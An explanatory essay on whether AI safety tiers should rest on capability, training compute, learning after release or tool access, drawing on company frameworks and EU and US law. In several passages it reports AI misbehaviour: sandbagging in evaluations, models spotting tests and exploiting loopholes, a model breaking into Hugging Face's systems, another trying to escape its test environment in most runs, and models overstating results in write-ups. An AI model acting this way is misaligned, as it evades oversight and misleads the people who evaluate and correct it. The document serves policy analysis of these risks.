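# Should AI safety tiers depend on how a system learns or on what it can do?

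## What a safety tier does and what it can be tied to

A safety tier is a class of AI systems that must meet the same set of safeguards. Developers and regulators use tiers to put effort where it is needed. A homework helper does not need the testing and security that a system able to help design a pathogen needs, so the stricter and costlier rules start only at a certain tier. People disagree about how to sort systems into tiers. Most current schemes sort them by what they can do, or by how much computation went into training them. Rival proposals sort them by whether they go on learning after release, whether they can change themselves, or what they can reach and act on through tools.

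The disagreement matters more now because many products keep changing after they are tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers test a snapshot of the system they are about to release, then treat the results as a description of what every user will meet. That works if the system stays the same, but chatbots now carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, software agents write files that they later read back, and in a few cases, such as the coding tool Cursor, developers update the model itself from live use. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in early 2026 that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore" (quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*). The "may" is important because evidence is needed to show whether systems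 that learn fail in ways that fixed ones do not.

### The parts of a tier scheme

A tier scheme has four parts. The trigger is the property that places a system in a tier. A measurement establishes whether a particular system has that property. The safeguards are what its developer must then do. The fourth part is an event that requires a new assessment, because the system and its uses change.

All four parts appear in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and, with variations, in the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission in 2025, and its text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers who sign the Code define tiers for each large-scale risk by a model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as its tendencies. The tiers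 must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer defines the next tier in advance. The developer also states in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Developers must reassess a model when something materially undermines the previous assessment. Examples include further training, access to additional tools, new uses of the model, and a serious incident or near miss.

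Under the Code, tools and further training are therefore already reasons for a developer to reassess a system, but the developer still mainly assesses capability. Much of the argument over triggers is about whether such properties should only prompt a reassessment or should determine the tier themselves.

Reassessment is the hardest part to get right for a system that changes a little every day. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, collects findings that changes to a system's model, memory, tools or workflow can each weaken safe behaviour that testers saw earlier. Checking the changes one at a time may not be enough, because properties that hold after each single update may fail once several kinds of update combine (*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to run a full test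 after every change to a general-purpose system that adapts separately to each user.

Laboratory biosafety uses a much older tier scheme. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each adds practices, equipment and building controls to the one below. Laboratories handle Marburg virus at level 4, for example. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a risk assessment determines the level, so the same organism can sit at different levels depending on what staff do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. The WHO, in a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, conceded that earlier editions had encouraged the view that the organism alone determines the level. Florida State University's *BSL-4* criteria also allow work to move to a lower level once researchers have enough data. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* cautions that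 no single document can identify every combination of risks and precautions.

For AI, the organism corresponds roughly to capability and the procedure to what people let the system do, so biosafety practice gives some support for judging the two together. It is a weaker guide to how tiers should treat learning, because a stored virus does not learn from the people who handle it.

### Training, weights and release

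A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights. The model produces an output, an algorithm works out how far the output fell short, and small changes to the weights make a better output more likely next time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences, or on an automatic check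 that code runs or a sum is right.

The developer next builds the model into a system by adding parts such as content filters, memory and web access. In the experts' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The system is released when people outside the company get access, though staff may have been using it for some time. Normally the weights stop changing at release. A model whose weights do not change while people use it is called a frozen model. The magazine *Transformer* explains that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights, and that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is using stored notes.

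How developers trained a model and whether it still learns are separate facts, although people describe both as "how it learns". A model can go through months of reinforcement learning and then stay frozen for as long as it is in use. Another may have had no reinforcement learning but be part of a system that rewrites its own notes every hour.

Training history can still produce surprises. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that became more likely to bring up goblins after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. That oddity came from training, so it would remain for every user of a frozen model, and a trigger based only on learning after release would miss it.

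### Four modes of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where a change is held and how long it lasts, which gives four modes.

A frozen system treats every request as if it were the first. One example is a translation tool that handles each sentence separately and keeps nothing.

In-context learning happens within a single conversation. The text so far is in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and influences what the model writes next. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to use British spelling, it does so until the chat ends, and a new chat starts without that instruction.

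In storage-based learning, a system writes to notes, files or a database and reads them later. An assistant that records a nut allergy in March and leaves nuts out of a recipe in April has learned this way, without any change to its weights.

Weight-based learning changes the model itself. For example, a text-prediction tool might adjust its weights every night based on which suggestions people accepted that day.

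Let *z*(*s*, *t*) be everything inside the system that can affect its behaviour after turn *t* of session *s*, including the conversation so far, stored notes and weights. The system's answer to an input *x* is then a draw from the probability distribution *p*( · | *z*(*s*, *t*), *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, *z*(0, 0), so the probability of any given answer depends only on the input. In the other modes, *z* changes with experience, so the probability of a given answer can differ between two people who ask the same question. A test before release samples the system at or near its starting value. Drift is the difference that develops between that tested system and the one in use.

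The terms "system" and "continual learning" cause confusion. A frozen *model* can be part of a *system* that learns, and with storage-based learning it usually is. Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context learning as the lowest level of continual learning. In a stricter sense, continual learning means a lasting change that comes from use after release, so it begins with storage. They exclude one-off retraining by a customer and new versions from the developer, because the system is not then adapting continuously and by itself. The exclusion is also practical, because a person decides on each such change and can test the result first.

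Some designs fall between storing information and updating the model's weights. Google's Titans architecture, which Transformer describes, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights while the core model stays frozen. In robotics, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports a move towards limiting changes after release to small, reversible modules and leaving the main weights alone. Anyone who writes a rule about weight updates has to decide whether changes to such modules count.

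Self-modification, in which a system changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights, overlaps with all this but raises a further problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) places that problem in the learning machinery. Studies of continual learning usually take the learning procedure as given or assume that outsiders control it. A self-modifying system may be able to change that procedure, and with it how the system responds to later correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly advises builders of working products to rule out self-modification of weights for now and to have a person review any new skill before the system keeps it permanently.

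### Capability, propensity, learning and access

For an assistant that handles a company's email, capability is whether it could write a convincing fraudulent message, and propensity is whether it tends to deceive people when honesty would get in the way of its task. Its mode of learning determines whether it may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday. Its tool access determines whether it can send the message or only leave a draft. Any one of these can change while the other three stay the same.

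*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff-scheduling system that can find the best allocation of work but keeps producing unfair ones because of a gender or age bias. A test of the system's best performance could miss this bias.

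Capability is also easy to confuse with access. The EU Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability, and access to tools as an "affordance", meaning something that the system's setting allows it to do. An administrator can withdraw access in a minute, but removing an ability generally means changing the model. The Code also lists learning new tasks and self-improvement as capabilities, so it treats learning as something a model might be able to do. A capability score alone does not show whether a given product in fact learns from its users.

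Some of these properties are also harder to measure than others. A developer can usually tell a product's tool access and mode of learning from its design. Capability requires testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Propensity is even harder to measure. Romero and colleagues built tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each question has a range of levels at which a system should choose the right answer. When a language model rated 8,374 of the questions without seeing the intended ranges, it matched both ends exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one step at both ends in 83.2%. That accuracy is respectable for a research tool, but it would be a shaky basis for a legal line where a single step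 decides which safeguards apply.

### Novel failures and four tests of a trigger

A tier based on known dangers should do reasonably well against them, but novel failures are a harder test. A novel failure is a harmful behaviour that no threat model or test for the system had listed before it occurred. A threat model is a detailed account of how harm might come about. The goblins were an unplanned side effect, but they do not qualify because a fondness for goblins is hardly harmful. A known failure that turns out to be more common than expected does not qualify either.

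Whether a failure counts as listed depends on how broadly the list is written. The EU Code names "loss of control" as one of four risks for every signatory, and almost any misbehaviour by an AI agent could be put under that heading after the fact. It is sensible to count a failure as listed only if the earlier description was specific enough to build a test from.

A trigger can work even for failures nobody has described, because it only has to put the right systems under closer watch, with tighter permissions or a way to undo changes, before the harm happens. Four tests show how well it does that.

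The obvious measure of a trigger is the share of failures that occurred in systems it had placed in a stricter tier. This measure isn't enough on its own, because a trigger that put every system in the top tier would score perfectly.

The number of harmless systems a trigger flags also matters. Suppose that 5 out of 200 systems will produce a novel failure. One trigger flags 100 systems and catches 4 of the 5. Another flags 10 and catches 3. Random selection would catch 2.5 on average by flagging 100 systems and 0.25 by flagging 10, so the broad trigger catches 1.6 times as many as chance and the narrow one 12 times as many. The broad trigger still catches one more failure, and whether that is worth 90 extra sets of safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost and how bad the failure is. Broad triggers are a concern in practice. The Code's chairs drafted its strictest duties with 5 to 15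 companies in mind, and warned that the law's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation might soon cover hundreds of models.

Triggers also differ in when they can apply. One based on a design choice can apply before anyone has built the product, whereas a capability test needs a model to run on. An incident report comes later still, after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. A deadline set at release is too late for some failures, because companies use their systems internally first.

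The remaining criterion is how easily a developer can avoid the trigger, deliberately or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a stronger one's outputs and gains much of its ability with far less computation. A distilled model could therefore stay below a compute threshold. Capability tests can also fail, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. If a rule covers only changes to a model's weights, a developer can avoid it by storing what the system learns in a memory file, even if the system's behaviour changes just as much.

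## The case for tiers based on dangerous capabilities

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models sort them by dangerous capabilities. Their frontier safety frameworks are published policies on which capabilities require stricter safeguards and what those safeguards are. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA, and puts capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

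Three of these policies matter most here because they cover the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models. They are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since July 8; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

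### From threat model to safeguards

Setting these tiers starts with a threat model. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability most closely if the ability could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure it, people could not have done the same thing with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind also covers nuclear and radiological threats and large-scale manipulation. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

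The next step is to write that ability down as a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give people with a basic technical background in the field "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

"Counterfactual" means that testers compare what people achieve with the model against what they could have achieved without it, and OpenAI sets the baseline as unlimited use of the tools of 2021. If the baseline were updated each year, it would include ever better chatbots, and no new model would ever seem to add much. The phrase "basic relevant technical background" rules out judging the model by how much it helps a professional virologist. "Known" leaves new pathogens to the Critical level. "Create" does not include using the weapon, whereas Anthropic's nearest equivalent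 covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" one. "Meaningful" is the loosest word. If 5 novices in 100 would succeed with 2021 tools and 8 in 100 with the model, the definition does not settle whether those three extra successes count.

Testers then try to get the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation, because an ordinary user's experience is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI runs the model at its highest settings, uses a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and adds the best available scaffold, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. If the company intends to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a narrow task, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

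Small gaps in elicitation can change the result greatly. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model tries a task N times and its best attempt counts. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on average. A tester who allows one attempt would report 10%, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a working answer would get one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much.

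A model may also deliberately underperform in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI finds this, it either changes its elicitation methods or assumes a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Full testing is expensive, so the companies do it in stages. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and chooses in advance which scores count as warning signs. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which should give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

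The decision rests on judgment as well as scores. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights.

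### Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. In early August, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. That level includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

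OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Some of those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

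By then OpenAI had slowed down. It paused some training for two weeks, partly because another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. When tested with requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, at first restricting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group.

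OpenAI had written in the framework that, for a Critical model, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In practice, it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations under tighter controls.

### Why ability makes a good trigger

A model can cause severe harm only if it has the abilities that harm requires. For example, a model that cannot help anyone make a nerve agent will not do so, whatever its tendencies and however it learns. Google DeepMind relies on this reasoning when it treats any model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk. A developer who can show that a model lacks the ability a harm requires does not have to estimate the model's propensity to cause it, which is hard to measure. Anthropic likewise expects that a developer's first arguments that the risk of AI sabotage is low can be simple and rest mostly on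 what its models cannot do.

A model that lacks an ability necessary for a harm cannot cause that harm. But many models with a dangerous ability will never cause harm, so the trigger will flag some systems that turn out to be safe. This reasoning also applies only to harms whose necessary abilities somebody has identified.

A capability test also applies to any design. In introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. A threshold that describes what a would-be poisoner could achieve with a model's help still makes sense, and would even if models began updating their weights every night. A memory file can get round a rule about weight updates, but a test of the whole system would still show whether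 it can write a working attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also does not depend on legal compute thresholds, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on OpenAI's legal duties.

Tests done before release can account for some of what a system might learn afterward if testers do some of that learning in advance. Suppose a company plans to sell a coding assistant that will update itself from customers' work. Before release, testers could fine-tune one copy on thousands of hacking exercises, fill another copy's memory with notes from successful attacks, and test both. If neither came near the threshold, ordinary use would be unlikely to bring the product to it, because most customers are not trying to teach it to hack.

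Fine-tuning a system before release to see what it could learn to do works as long as the testers try harder than anyone will later. Google DeepMind tests more conservatively for misuse because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own staff do. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. Fine-tuning before release can therefore raise the estimate of what a system might learn to do, but it cannot set a firm ceiling. It also provides little evidence about the system's tendencies. For example, a test of hacking skill would not reveal that six months with one impatient customer had made an assistant careless about permissions.

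Some evidence suggests that thresholds change what companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers, which it deployed with its stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably have forced some changes at OpenAI anyway. Still, both companies had written down what they would do before they had a product waiting for release, when such promises are easiest to make.

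### Self-improvement as an ability

The three companies define self-improvement by its results, chiefly how much a model speeds up AI research or how much of that research it could take over. Their definitions don't require a program that rewrites itself, which is how people often picture self-improvement. Google DeepMind states its response as a security level, based on a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights.

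| Threshold | What places a model there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified |
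| Anthropic, automated R&D | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly through automation | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Security level 3 |
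| Google DeepMind, automation | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

To explain its doubling threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computation and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so effective computation grows 9-fold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when that increase happens in one year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on other things, such as the computers available for experiments. On the same assumptions, progress at five times the normal rate would bring an increase of about 59,000-fold (9^5) in a year. OpenAI measures its Critical level against 2024 and Anthropic uses a different baseline, so the two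 thresholds are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's appears to be much higher.

None of these definitions requires a model to change its own weights. A frozen model can help to build its successor, which is the best argument for treating self-improvement as an ability. Suppose engineers use a frozen model, A, to write training code, design experiments and produce practice problems, and then use the results to train model B. B then helps to build C. A rule based only on learning after release would put all three in the lowest tier, because all three are frozen. Yet each generation is better than the last, partly because of the models' own work, and the pace of improvement may increase. The same rule would put a phone keyboard that adjusts its weights every night in a higher tier, even though it will never do AI research.

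Flaws could spread in the same way. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage in important settings. It expects this threshold to apply soonest to systems used inside AI companies, where they might influence how their successors learn and distort the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind expects faster progress to come more from groups of models built into a company's working methods than from any one model. It may use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests of the model, because it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

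The example of A, B and C shows that a trigger based only on learning after release would miss a danger that all three companies take seriously, though it gives no reason to think that such learning is safe.

One indication of how close models are to these thresholds is Anthropic's estimate, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share rose steeply, but Claude was still a long way from replacing the whole research staff.

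It is probably some way from doubling progress too. Suppose the share refers to researchers' time, the work that Claude led now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before. The company would then finish in 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude would have to lead half the work for the company to double its speed, and 80% for a fivefold increase. This estimate is rough because it leaves out projects that nobody would have attempted without AI and assumes all work is equally important.

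Epoch AI, a research group, got much weaker results for automation in October 2026 ("Can AI automate AI R&D yet?"). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

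Both findings can be right. Much of an AI company's research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a model can lead a good deal of that work without being able to invent an important new method. Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This matters for the thresholds because a company that relies on AI to do research may also rely on it for evidence about how capable and how safe its models are.

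### Unclear thresholds and who judges them

Some of the best evidence against capability thresholds comes from Anthropic, which wrote in its February 2026 post on version 3.0 that it had found pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

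Similar doubts arose about whether models could automate AI research. The same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability. It admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

An unclear threshold can still be useful if a company is willing to act on a suspicion that a model has crossed it. Safeguards are worth having when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, multiplied by the loss they would prevent if it has, is greater than their cost. If the possible loss is 20 times the cost, a 5% chance is enough to break even. Anthropic did roughly this when it applied stricter safeguards to models that it could not confidently place below the threshold. A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's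 lower thresholds when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

Persuading other people is harder. A rival that puts the probability at 2% has no reason to follow, and a regulator may have to prove its case. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but concluded that its own uncertainty had weakened its argument. It has since stopped tying its main recommendations to fixed safety levels. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. This is more flexible but gives outsiders less to hold the company to, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what a good argument looks like.

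The amount of doubt depends on the subject. OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating less than four weeks after being unable to rule one out. Testers can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works, but they cannot ask a hundred novices to make and release a pathogen, so in biology they have to rely on substitutes.

Outside reviewers have also criticised the wording of companies' frameworks and the lack of independent checks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. The threshold requires AI to automate hackers' work, and the critique warns that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it can do that. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that policy, welcomes the company's new lower thresholds but finds that the policy still depends on internal judgment, with little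 outside accountability.

Anthropic has a similar problem. Its policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and if the published report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also ask for a review. Even so, if Anthropic were too optimistic about a model, it could wrongly place the model below the threshold, and no outside review would be guaranteed.

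### Late warnings and unlisted harms

Another objection is that OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement would be reached too late. One of the two ways to reach it is to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would go through about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before meeting the condition. OpenAI itself says that progress at that speed could leave its oversight unable to spot and deal with new risks.

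OpenAI intends the other route, a superhuman research scientist, as an earlier sign, but it does not define "superhuman" further, so arguing over whether a model qualifies could take months. The High level comes well before Critical, but the only response the framework lists for it is stronger security. That would help prevent theft but do much less about a model that was making unnoticed mistakes in its successor's training.

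Anthropic's threshold is lower and lets the company act when it expects progress to double, without waiting to observe it. Anthropic also accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A simple one would be the share of research that AI leads, which the company already estimates. Reaching 10%, for example, might require people to check all AI-written training code, and reaching 50% might require an outside review. Such figures would be somewhat arbitrary, and the ratings behind them would need independent checks, but the safeguards would at least begin before progress had sped up.

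Novel failures are a more basic difficulty, because the frameworks begin with a list of foreseeable harms. Nobody has worked out which abilities an unforeseen harm requires, so a model could cause one while staying below every threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also leaves out much that people would want to prevent, such as a staff-scheduling system treating women unfairly, which requires no dangerous ability.

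Defenders of capability tiers can reasonably reply that safeguards do not have to be as narrow as the threshold that triggers them. Astra reached Critical because of its hacking skills, but the isolation and monitoring that followed could also catch misbehaviour unrelated to hacking. General ability probably makes many unlisted harms possible too, so it makes sense to look for unexpected harms in the most capable models. This reply is weaker for less capable models with wide permissions, which could do a lot of damage without coming near any threshold.

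The companies have already begun to consider more than capability. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and evading notice. A model could therefore cross it because people relied on it more or gave it more access, even if it became no more capable. OpenAI tested Astra's tendencies as well as its skills. In OpenAI's simulation of a difficult hacking exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it was the more dangerous of the two by capability alone.

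In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its framework along these lines to better reflect both future models and "the environments in which they operate". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training safeguards. None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9 was a new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release.

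The April 2025 version therefore appears to still be in force. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

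## The case for tiers based on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen a simpler criterion than the AI companies have. They sort models by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, whereas applying a capability threshold requires a working model, expensive tests and considerable judgment.

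### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act formally defines its strictest class of general-purpose models by capability, as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. But its main threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which it presumes that a model belongs in that class. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that disagrees must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

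California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies as soon as a developer starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that legislators copied the act's framework requirements from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

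| Law | Line | In force | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Since January 2026 | All developers: publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments |
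| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with the heaviest duties again on developers with revenue above $500 million |

Penalties differ greatly between the EU and California. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's fines apply only to the large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

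The American thresholds may not last. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but a draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Estimating training compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

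C = 6ND

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters (roughly, the weights the model uses for each token) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so *N* can be much smaller than the advertised size. The European Commission gives the same formula for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token.

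A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would train the model above in about three weeks.

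Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. This matters only for models close to the threshold, but developers have a reason to aim just below it.

### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute triggers in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They propose using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and other methods then help decide what safeguards those models need.

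Training compute works well as a trigger for safety tiers because developers know it early. A company has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the total in advance. The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the run starts and to notify it at that point if they expect to exceed the threshold. None of the other triggers can apply this early, before anyone has seen what the model can do.

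Training compute is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. An auditor can check a developer's figure against its chip records and bills, which leaves much less to argue about than whether a model could automate research. California wants to keep these advantages. Its Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions each year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

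Compute is a useful filter only if it is related to danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) bases this connection on scaling laws, the regular improvement researchers see when they train larger models on more data, and calls the resulting thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

A compute trigger has an advantage over the companies' capability thresholds for novel failures because it doesn't start from a list of harms. A very large model gets extra scrutiny even if nobody has foreseen how it will go wrong. How much this helps depends on what the scrutiny covers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a short list of conduct, including help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from human control, so risk assessments under the law could still overlook other kinds of harm.

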